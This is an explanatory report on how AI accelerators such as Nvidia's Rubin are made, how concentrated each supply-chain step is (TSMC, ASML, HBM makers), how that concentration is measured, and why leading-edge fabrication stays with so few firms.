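# The concentration of AI chip manufacturing and design, its geopolitical risks, and proposals for joint ownership

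## How an AI chip is made and which firms make it

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. For almost all advanced accelerators, an American company designs the chip, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and two South Korean firms and one American firm supply the memory that sits beside it. A disruption at any of these companies would delay AI development nearly everywhere. Governments have responded by restricting exports, subsidising factories at home and, in some cases, buying shares in chip companies. Another proposal is for several states to own the crucial firms or plants jointly.

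This section follows one chip, Nvidia's Rubin GPU, through the production chain. Rubin's first quarter of production shipments ended on 25 October 2026, and the Vera Rubin platform built around it brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

### Fabless firms and foundries

Nvidia designs chips but is "fabless", meaning that it owns no chip factory, or "fab". It pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to produce its chips. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing and so avoids many of the costs and risks of running plants. AMD, Broadcom and Google also use foundries to make their accelerators. Broadcom sells its own chips and also helps customers such as Google turn their accelerator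 designs into a form that a foundry can manufacture.

This division of labour goes back to 1987, when the engineer Morris Chang founded TSMC. As Klingler-Vidra (2026) explains in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, TSMC would make chips for other firms and sell none of its own, so a designer could hand over its plans without giving them to a competitor. Intel and Samsung kept the older arrangement of designing and manufacturing their own chips, though they also make chips for other firms.

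Elon Musk's Terafab project in Texas would put every stage of production in one facility. In October 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said possible cooperation with Terafab was under discussion, but he wanted TSMC to run any fab involved, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

### From specification to masks

A chip begins as a specification of how much calculation it should do, at what numerical precision, with how much memory and on how much power. Architects turn this into a plan of repeating blocks. The main block in Nvidia's Rubin GPU is the streaming multiprocessor, a cluster of arithmetic units with its own control logic. Each GPU has 224 of these blocks and 336 billion transistors in all. The Vera central processor that works alongside Rubin uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank controls.

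Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, and design software converts that code into a physical layout, simulates it and checks it against the foundry's rules. The dominant suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Germany's Siemens, which entered the market by buying the American company Mentor Graphics. The rules are specific to one manufacturing process at one foundry, so moving a finished design from TSMC to Samsung means redoing much of the physical layout, which takes many months.

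Sending the finished layout to the foundry is called tape-out. Rubin had passed this stage by 2025, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Production shipments followed about a year later.

The foundry then makes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Light blurs at these dimensions, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask in advance to make it print correctly. Calculating the distortions takes enormous amounts of computing, and TSMC does some of it on Nvidia's own GPUs. Nvidia says this improves cost-effectiveness or cycle time by 20–50% over ordinary processors. The leading manufacturers make their most advanced masks themselves, but they buy the blank plates mainly from two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC.

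### Printing the wafer

Chips start on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The fab lays down a thin film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the mask's pattern onto it, develops the image and etches away the parts of the film left exposed. Repeating this cycle for dozens of layers takes months. Most of the machines for depositing, etching and cleaning come from Applied Materials and Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan. KLA, another Californian firm, is the leading maker of inspection machines.

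The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML makes the machines for it. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second, turning them into plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source. ASML also sells a newer version, called High-NA EUV, that prints finer detail. Wei told investors in October 2026 that TSMC will use it in volume production only once it is mature and worth the price, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*.

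An EUV machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, at a time. That limits the size of a single die, the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip. Each of Rubin's two dies is close to the limit, at around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. A wafer has room for roughly 65 whole dies of that size, enough for about 32 GPUs if every die worked.

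Not every die works. The share that does is called the yield, and it is lowest for large dies because each has more area where a defect can occur. Designers compensate by including spare blocks. HWCooling counted 248 streaming multiprocessors across the GPU's two dies in Nvidia's diagram. Nvidia sells the GPU with 224 in use, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still go into the top product.

TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin chip on its 3nm process, and TrendForce relayed reports that volume production began early in 2026. Neither TSMC nor Nvidia had named the plant when Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia prepares vera rubin for next ai wave* came out. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4nm chips. NOWnews reports that its second Arizona fab will start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and that its second Japanese fab will bring 3nm production to Japan in 2028. That leaves Taiwan, where TSMC's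 3nm fabs are in the southern city of Tainan.

### What "3 nm" means

Process names once corresponded roughly to the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, but they no longer match any measurement on the chip. In a "3 nm" process, the gates are about 48 nm apart and the finest wires repeat about every 23 nm. TSMC expects its A14 process, which follows its 2 nm process, to increase logic density by almost 20%, according to Focus Taiwan. The name A14 suggests 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm. If the names were real lengths, the same area would hold about twice as many transistors, since (2/1.4)² is about 2.

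Process names show the order of one company's generations. Each new generation brings some mix of higher speed and lower power use. A14, for example, offers 10–15% more speed at the same power, or 25–30% less power at the same speed. Comparing names between companies is risky because companies choose their own. In 2021, Intel gave the name "Intel 7" to a process it had previously called 10nm. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes 7nm chips with older ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and tends to lower the yield.

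The leading edge means the most advanced processes in volume production at a given time. In late 2026 that is 2nm, which TSMC has made in volume at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung since the end of 2025. Rubin is therefore one generation behind. Samsung and Intel are the only other firms that manufacture at the leading edge, and TSMC makes more than 90% of the output, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

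### Memory, packaging and testing

A GPU needs fast memory because it has to read a language model's parameters again for each piece of text the model produces. Nvidia describes text generation as limited more by the memory system than by arithmetic. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically through the silicon. Rubin has eight stacks, according to SemiAnalysis, each twelve dies high. That makes 96 memory dies per GPU, with a total capacity of 288 gigabytes.

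SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia buys from all three. Supply is tight enough that Nvidia orders years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts were the main cause.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one accelerator. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), sets the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The assembly then goes onto a substrate made by Taiwanese firms such as Unimicron and Kinsus. CoWoS capacity is also scarce; Wei told investors that TSMC expands it sharply every year and still cannot meet demand.

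Packaging is another reason not to treat the Arizona fabs as a replacement for those in Taiwan. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, as Mint notes, so wafers made in Phoenix must be shipped there to be made into accelerators. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and intends to package chips in Arizona as well. It has not announced when packaging will start or how much capacity it will have, according to Mynavi News' *TSMCが米アリゾナ第5工場に着工、A14までの先端プロセスと先端パッケージングを米国内に集積* (2026).

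Manufacturers test the dies while they are still on the wafer, because joining a defective processor to eight good memory stacks would waste the memory. They test again after packaging. Specialists such as Taiwan's KYEC do much of this testing, using equipment from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States.

### From package to data centre

Customers usually buy whole racks rather than individual chips. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, and Nvidia links the GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one large accelerator. The GPUs in one rack contain 576 stacks of memory and 144 processor dies, which would take more than two wafers to make even if no die were defective.

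Taiwanese contract manufacturers, chiefly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of these systems. Suppliers are much easier to find at this stage. Nvidia (2026) says that more than 350 factories in 30 countries help produce its Vera Rubin systems. Some assembly has moved to Mexico and the United States. The table lists the main firms at each step, with their home countries and most important sites.

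| Step | Main firms and home countries | Main sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google (United States) | California; no fabs for accelerators |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens (Germany) | Offices, mostly in the United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | Veldhoven; Oberkochen and Ditzingen; San Diego |
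| Other wafer tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | California, Texas, Singapore, Malaysia; Miyagi, Yamanashi, Kumamoto |
| Wafer processing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Hsinchu, Tainan, Kaohsiung; Phoenix |
| | Samsung (South Korea) | Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek; Taylor, Texas |
| | Intel (United States) | Oregon, Arizona; Ireland |
| | SMIC (China), behind the leading edge | Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen |
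| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | Icheon, Cheongju; Pyeongtaek, Cheonan |
| | Micron (United States) | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung, Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL (Taiwan); Intel (United States) | Western Taiwan; New Mexico, Malaysia |
| Testing | KYEC (Taiwan) | Hsinchu and Miaoli |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |

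### A chain that no country holds

The firms in this supply chain depend on one another. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print leading-edge wafers, and American and Japanese tools to keep its fabs running. ASML needs mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources from California. Nvidia has the most valuable designs in the industry, but it can't sell chips unless TSMC makes them and a memory company, usually a Korean one, supplies the HBM. SK Hynix buys EUV machines from ASML and has TSMC make the bottom die of its newest memory stacks.

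The United States comes closest to having all the firms needed to make an AI chip. It has the designers, most of the software and tools, Intel and Micron, but it has no maker of EUV machines and sends its best Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging. China has capable designers, including Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, which Nvidia lists as competitors, but no Chinese foundry has an EUV machine. Klingler-Vidra puts China's self-sufficiency in semiconductors at about 33%. In March 2026, Chinese chip executives proposed raising that to 80% by 2030, with fully domestic equipment for the 7nm and 14nm generations, which are well behind the one Rubin uses.

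A chokepoint is a production step that few suppliers control and that users cannot quickly replace. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts EUV lithography, HBM and advanced packaging as chokepoints because each has few or no ready substitutes. Akimitsu argues that losing one of these inputs altogether does much more damage than a higher price, since each makes up only a small part of the final cost. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control of such bottlenecks can give states and companies a power that does not come directly from military strength.

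Countries that lack this power can try to build their own plants, bargain with those that have it, or seek a share in existing plants. An open question is whether several countries should jointly own something that everyone needs but only a few firms and places hold.

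## How concentration is measured

An industry can be concentrated in four senses: few firms do the work, few countries own those firms, the work happens in few places, or few governments have legal authority over it. These are easy to confuse in TSMC's case, because its headquarters, most of its fabs and its main regulator are all in Taiwan. Elsewhere in the supply chain the four do not coincide, and a policy can change one without changing the other three.

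The United States has a far larger share of chip ownership than of chip production. In 2019 American companies made 49% of the world's semiconductor sales, but only 12% of manufacturing capacity was in the United States. These figures come from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a joint study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. Legal authority is harder to measure. ASML is a Dutch firm, but only 32% of the suppliers for its EUV machines are in the Netherlands, while North America and Asia have 27% each. Any government with authority over an essential part may be able to hold up the whole machine.

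Published statistics often mix these senses. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) assigns design, software, equipment and materials to the country where a company has its headquarters, but wafer fabrication and packaging to the country where the plant is located, so a TSMC fab in Arizona counts as American and a Micron fab in Taichung counts as Taiwanese. Headquarters location is also only a proxy for ownership, since a company's shareholders can live anywhere.

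### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) reduces concentration to one number. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four. In 2023, American competition authorities lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

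The index can be calculated from the shares of places as well as firms. Suppose a Taiwanese firm makes 90% of some product, all of it in Taiwan, and a Korean firm makes the other 10% in Korea. The firm index and the place index are both 90² + 10² = 8,200. If the Taiwanese firm moves a third of its production to the United States, the shares by place become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the place index falls to 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. The firm index stays at 8,200 because each firm still makes the same amount. An earthquake in Taiwan would now stop less of the supply, but a bad decision by the Taiwanese firm's managers could do as much damage as before. If several foreign governments instead bought half of that firm's stock, ownership would be more spread out, but neither index would change.

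The market shares that countries can regulate may add up to more than 100%, because two countries can have legal authority over the same production. After the move, Taiwan could still regulate the firm's whole 90% through its head office, while the United States could regulate the 30% made on its soil. With Korea's 10%, the total is 130%.

Akimitsu calculated the index along the AI supply chain from figures available in July 2026. The last column of the table is 10,000 divided by the index.

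| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

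The quality of the data varies. The figures for design software, packaging and memory are for 2025 and come from market-research firms, TrendForce for the first two and Counterpoint for memory. The figure for AI models covers a single day on one platform, OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so their score required no market survey.

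Akimitsu squares only the shares of named firms, so the packaging score is 90², or 8,100. If one rival held the remaining 10%, the score would rise only to 8,200. For memory, a leader with 57% and two followers with 22% and 21% would produce a score of exactly 4,174. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, only analysts' estimate that a single firm, which must be Nvidia, supplies 86% of them. That share alone would add 86², or 7,396, to the index.

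The measured concentration of AI models depends on whether they are grouped by developer or by the developer's nationality. The index for frontier models grouped by developer was around 490 in 2025, far below the threshold for high concentration. The index by nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 value is imprecise because it is based on only 23 models, but the gap between the two measures is much too large to be due to chance.

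### Why published shares disagree

TSMC had 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) uses the same data and lists Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. The five largest foundries' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 5,350, nearly all of it from TSMC.

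Other researchers get slightly different results for the same market. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share at 73% in the second quarter and 75% in the third. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects 67.8% for 2026 as a whole, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*. These gaps are small enough that they could come from which companies and sales each firm includes.

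Estimates of TSMC's share differ much more when the market is defined more broadly. Counterpoint also tracks "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging and testing companies, makers of photomasks, and firms such as Intel that manufacture their own chips. TSMC had 38% of that market in 2025, according to Index.vn's *Global semiconductor foundry market posts record revenue of $320 billion in 2025* (2026). By this definition, the second-largest company is ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, rather than Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025*.

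TSMC's share is smaller still when measured against all semiconductors. DIGITIMES puts foundry revenue for 2026 at $262 billion and the value of all semiconductors at more than $1.6 trillion. TSMC's foundry revenue would be about $178 billion, or roughly 11% of the semiconductor total. The comparison is loose because the price of Nvidia's chips includes what Nvidia pays TSMC. Memory makes up 57% of the total after growing several-fold in a year, so TSMC's share can shrink even while its sales are growing rapidly.

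The right share depends on what the buyer needs. Akimitsu argues for drawing the market's boundary where substitution becomes hard. For a company that wants an AI accelerator made, 11% and 38% are both far too low, since a memory plant or a packaging company cannot process the wafers. Even 72.5% is probably too low, because the foundry market includes companies such as GlobalFoundries that work only with older processes.

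### Where "over 90%" comes from

The best-known statistic about Taiwan is that it makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips. The number goes back to a chart in BCG and SIA's 2021 study, which shows that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. These processes accounted for 2% of the world's total chipmaking capacity that year, and Taiwan had about 20% of that total.

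The 10 nm cut-off also affected the result. Intel was making chips in the United States on its 10 nm process, but the chart shows no American capacity in the band, so the band evidently excluded that process.

People often repeated the 92% figure without its date. SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* gives it as the current share without a year. Akimitsu lists it among market figures for 2025, although the cited source dates from 2021. BCG and SIA had already replaced the figure in their 2024 update. There, Varadarajan and colleagues put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022, and they expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032.

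*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) has the most recent figures. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, but the numbers come from TrendForce and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). According to TrendForce, TSMC had 69% of advanced capacity at the end of 2025, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. More than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan, and an even higher share of its advanced capacity, so Taiwan has between 62% and 69% of the three firms' advanced capacity.

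TrendForce's separate estimates by country fit that range for Taiwan. They put its share at about 68% in 2021 and 56% in 2030, which implies about 63% in 2025 if the decline is steady. The estimates for South Korea, 8% in 2021 and 7% in 2030, are much lower than Samsung's 21%, so the two series probably cover different sets of plants.

All these numbers depend on where "advanced" begins. TrendForce starts at 16 nm, which includes many chips years behind an AI accelerator. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, counts only 5 nm as leading edge. ITRI expects Taiwan to have 61% of capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029 if every company builds its announced capacity on time. Samsung and Intel have already adjusted their schedules, so Taiwan's actual share may be higher. A very narrow definition can produce odd results.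 TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* reports that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third.

The best current figure for Taiwan's share of advanced capacity is therefore about two-thirds. Mint's estimate that TSMC makes over 90% of leading-edge chips can still be correct, because it measures one company's output rather than Taiwan's capacity. A half-empty or low-yield Samsung line counts as much toward capacity as a full, efficient one but produces far fewer working chips. None of these figures covers AI accelerators alone. Taiwan's share of those is probably well above two-thirds, since TSMC makes almost all of them and does most of its advanced work in Taiwan.

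### When a concentrated step is a chokepoint

BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) refers to more than 50 "chokepoints" in the supply chain. The number matches an earlier BCG and SIA count of steps at which one region has over 65% of the world market. This threshold measures only concentration, and BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* notes that the level of risk differs from step to step. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the word similarly, for places where a few organisations control the flow of something others need.

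Neither use accounts for how long buyers would need to replace a supplier. A supplier with 90% of the market has little power over buyers who can find another source within weeks, while one with 50% may have a great deal if finding another source takes five years. A market with few suppliers is therefore a chokepoint only if replacing one would take longer than buyers could manage on stocks and other suppliers' spare capacity.

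The HHI measures only the first condition. Competition authorities use it to judge mergers, where the main worry is higher prices. With a chokepoint, the worry is losing the input altogether, since even a large price rise can matter little. If a metal makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%.

Cobalt refining is highly concentrated, yet many users can do without cobalt. China refines 79% of the world's supply, which gives an HHI of 6,241 by country, well above the score for high-bandwidth memory. Many electric-car batteries contain cobalt, but Akimitsu notes that lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain none, grew from about 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. A carmaker that lost its cobalt supply could switch to these batteries, which factories already produce in huge numbers. Cobalt refining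 is therefore no longer much of a chokepoint for electric cars, though it was in 2020, when the alternative was still scarce.

China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and no other material can take its place. China could therefore cause a serious shortage, but it probably wouldn't be permanent, because aluminium refineries elsewhere already process ore that contains gallium. They would need new equipment to recover it, but no new mine.

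The same contrast exists among the chemicals that fabs use. Many companies know how to make hydrofluoric acid, and it is expensive to transport, so Varadarajan and colleagues expect producers to set up near new fabs. Makers of EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, sell small volumes of a product that is very hard to make, and they hesitate to produce it far from their main plants because they fear losing trade secrets or quality.

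High-bandwidth memory, with an HHI of 4,174, is less concentrated than cobalt refining but much closer to a true chokepoint, because all three suppliers are already short of capacity and an accelerator designed around this memory cannot simply use another kind. Leading-edge wafer processing is even more clearly short of capacity and hard to substitute. A customer that has adapted its chip for another foundry still needs that foundry to have room. If it does not, somebody has to build a new fab, which can take more than five years.

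## Why advanced fabrication stays with so few firms

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made chips on the most advanced process. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. The others dropped out a few at a time, mostly because they judged that their sales could not cover the cost of the next process. The foundry GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, when it cancelled its 7 nm process. A company with enough money to enter today would still lack manufacturing experience, customers and nearby suppliers, and each of these is hard to get without the others.

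### The cost of a fab

A production module that starts about 20,000 wafers a month on a 2 nm-class process costs an estimated $25–35 billion (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). Most of the money goes to machines. In its application for local tax relief on a possible site in Brazos County, Texas, TSMC budgets $14 billion of $22.6 billion for tools and equipment. One EUV machine can cost $400 million (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, 2026).

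A foundry pays nearly all of this before it sells a chip, so its cost per wafer depends heavily on how full the fab is. For simplicity, this example spreads the full cost of a $30 billion module over five years. At full output the module processes 1.2 million wafers in that time, so the investment adds $25,000 to the cost of each wafer, before materials, power or staff. At half output it adds $50,000. A newcomer with too few orders therefore has much higher costs per wafer than an established foundry, even if it owns the same machines and runs them equally well.

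Each new generation of chip technology requires another round of heavy investment. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei told analysts that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years. Work on the next process has to start long before the current one has paid for itself. TSMC spent $101 billion on capital investment over the three years to 2025, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and has budgeted another $60–64 billion for 2026.

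Profits from older processes help fund new ones. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm at the end of 2022 but did not expect the process to reach the company's average gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, until the second half of 2026. Meanwhile, the start of 2 nm production was lowering that average by 3 to 4 percentage points. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts that margins generally become very high once the company has written off the machines. A newcomer goes through the same expensive early years without profits from paid-off fabs.

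### Yield and learning

The simplest model of yield treats defects as falling on the wafer at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average, a die of area A catches A·D of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A·D)

Each of Rubin's two dies measures about 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², about 45% of such dies are good, or 29 of the roughly 65 whole dies on a wafer. At 0.2 defects per cm², about 20% are good, or 13 per wafer. The wafer costs the same either way, so each good die costs 2.2 times as much at the higher defect density.

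The effect of defects on cost depends heavily on die size. For a 1 cm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, the same two defect densities give yields of 90% and 82%, and the cost difference shrinks to about 10%. A foundry with a somewhat higher defect density can therefore compete for phone chips but still be far too expensive for AI accelerators.

Real yields differ from those the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula assumes, and spare blocks rescue some of the dies that defects hit. The formula also ignores the loss of dies that work but run too slowly or draw too much power. Foundries seldom publish the numbers needed to compare their yields. In July 2026 Wei reported a yield close to 90% for A14, but on a 256-megabit test memory, which is much smaller than an accelerator. If the memory had a fiftieth of the area of an 8 cm²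 die, the formula would give a yield of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, for the larger die. TSMC plans volume production in 2028, so it still has time to reduce defects.

Defect density falls with practice because each wafer gives engineers another chance to trace a fault to a machine setting, a batch of chemicals or one of many hundreds of steps. The foundry that processes the most wafers learns fastest, and its lower costs bring in more orders, which give it more wafers to learn from. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, so its engineers also see a far wider range of faults than engineers at a company that mostly makes its own designs.

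Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have it from experience and can't fully write it down. Intel had the machines, the money and decades of experience, but its yields were still uneven on 18A, its newest process in production. 18A combined two features new to Intel's fabs, a transistor whose gate surrounds the current on all sides and power wiring on the back of the wafer. In early 2026 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that "some wafers are yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026). Intel did not expect normal industry yields until 2027. TSMC has trouble moving such knowledge too. It starts each new process in Taiwan because, as Wei explained in TSMC's April call, production has to stay closely integrated with research and development.

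### Why customers stay

Before a customer can use a foundry for full production, it has to study the foundry's process, make test chips and plan capacity with the foundry. Wei says this takes about five years from start to full production. During that time, the customer reveals its future products to the foundry and depends on it to deliver them.

TSMC has no products of its own that a customer's secrets could improve. Intel sells processors, and Samsung sells phones and the chips inside them. Both can promise to keep their foundry staff apart from their product staff, but a chip designer has to take that promise on trust. Intel and Tesla are TSMC customers even though both plan to compete with it.

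TSMC also restrains its prices. Wei told analysts in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that customers could not survive such a sudden rise. The restraint makes commercial sense because a customer that feels overcharged has a reason to pay for a rival's development. Wei also said in April that TSMC does not favour particular customers when capacity is short, though outsiders cannot check how it allocates its wafers.

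Customers' trust in TSMC matters less when TSMC has no spare capacity. At a ceremony in Phoenix in December 2026, with the heads of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm present, Wei said, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. Companies that can't get enough wafers from TSMC may try a foundry they would otherwise have avoided, so the shortage is probably the best opportunity TSMC's rivals have had in years.

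### How Taiwan got its start

Private investors alone would probably not have founded TSMC. Taiwan's government had spent the previous decade building up chipmaking expertise through its research institute ITRI, which licensed a process from the American company RCA in 1976, sent engineers to the United States to learn it and built a pilot plant. When TSMC was founded in 1987, the government supplied almost half of its capital. The Dutch electronics company Philips put in a little over a quarter, along with technology and patent licences, and Taiwanese businesses provided the rest, some under official pressure.

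TSMC began in 1987 in a plant that belonged to ITRI, with a process about two generations behind the best in the industry. Many small design companies wanted cheap, reliable capacity for fairly simple chips, so TSMC could earn money from them while it caught up over the following decade. A government today can supply the same patient capital, but its company would be chasing a leader that invests $60 billion a year, and making simple chips would give it little of the practice it needs to make AI accelerators.

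Location also helped. The government had opened the Hsinchu Science Park in 1980, close to ITRI and two universities with strong engineering departments. Suppliers of chemicals, parts, packaging and testing gathered nearby, and a technician could reach a stalled machine within hours. TSMC later built fabs in Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung, all on the same high-speed rail line. The cluster keeps growing because suppliers settle where the most chips are made. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) counts 13 TSMC chipmaking and packaging plants in development in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere.

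### Why ASML alone sells EUV machines

Foundries own similar machines and differ in how well they use them. In EUV lithography, no second company has a machine to sell.

Philips and the Dutch equipment maker ASM founded ASML as a joint venture in 1984, when the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon were becoming the leaders in lithography. American national laboratories did much of the early work on EUV in the 1990s, with money from a group of chipmakers led by Intel. The American government let ASML join the programme but excluded Nikon and Canon. In 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main American lithography company.

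The remaining engineering work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took almost two decades. The hardest part was making a light source bright enough to print wafers at a profitable speed. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy 23% of ASML between them and to put €1.38 billion into its research, because they all needed EUV machines but didn't want to build them themselves. The next year ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company developing the light source. Chipmakers first used EUV in volume production around 2019, by which time Nikon and Canon had given up on it.

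A second supplier of EUV machines would face a very small market. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, nearly all to five chipmakers, and those sales would have to repay two development programmes instead of one. The newcomer would also need mirrors of a quality only Zeiss has achieved, and Zeiss developed them together with ASML, which owns almost a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business. A chipmaker would then have to risk a fab worth tens of billions of dollars on an untried machine, while ASML learns from every machine already running in its customers' fabs.

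Chipmakers can buy more machines from ASML, but the supply grows slowly. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. Funding alone is unlikely to produce a competing machine within a decade.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's expansion abroad is the best test of whether it can reproduce its abilities outside Taiwan. The company announced its Phoenix project in 2020 with a budget of $12 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). It raised the pledge to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. The plan now includes ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

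President Donald Trump said TSMC had pledged $365 billion when the company broke ground for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026, but a TSMC spokesperson told reporters that the figure was still $265 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. The extra $100 billion probably came from a misunderstanding. AP reports that Wei, while introducing Trump, described how the project had grown, including announcing "another $100 billion", and joked that every meeting with Trump required one. Trump then repeated the higher total several times and corrected his commerce secretary, who had used the lower one.

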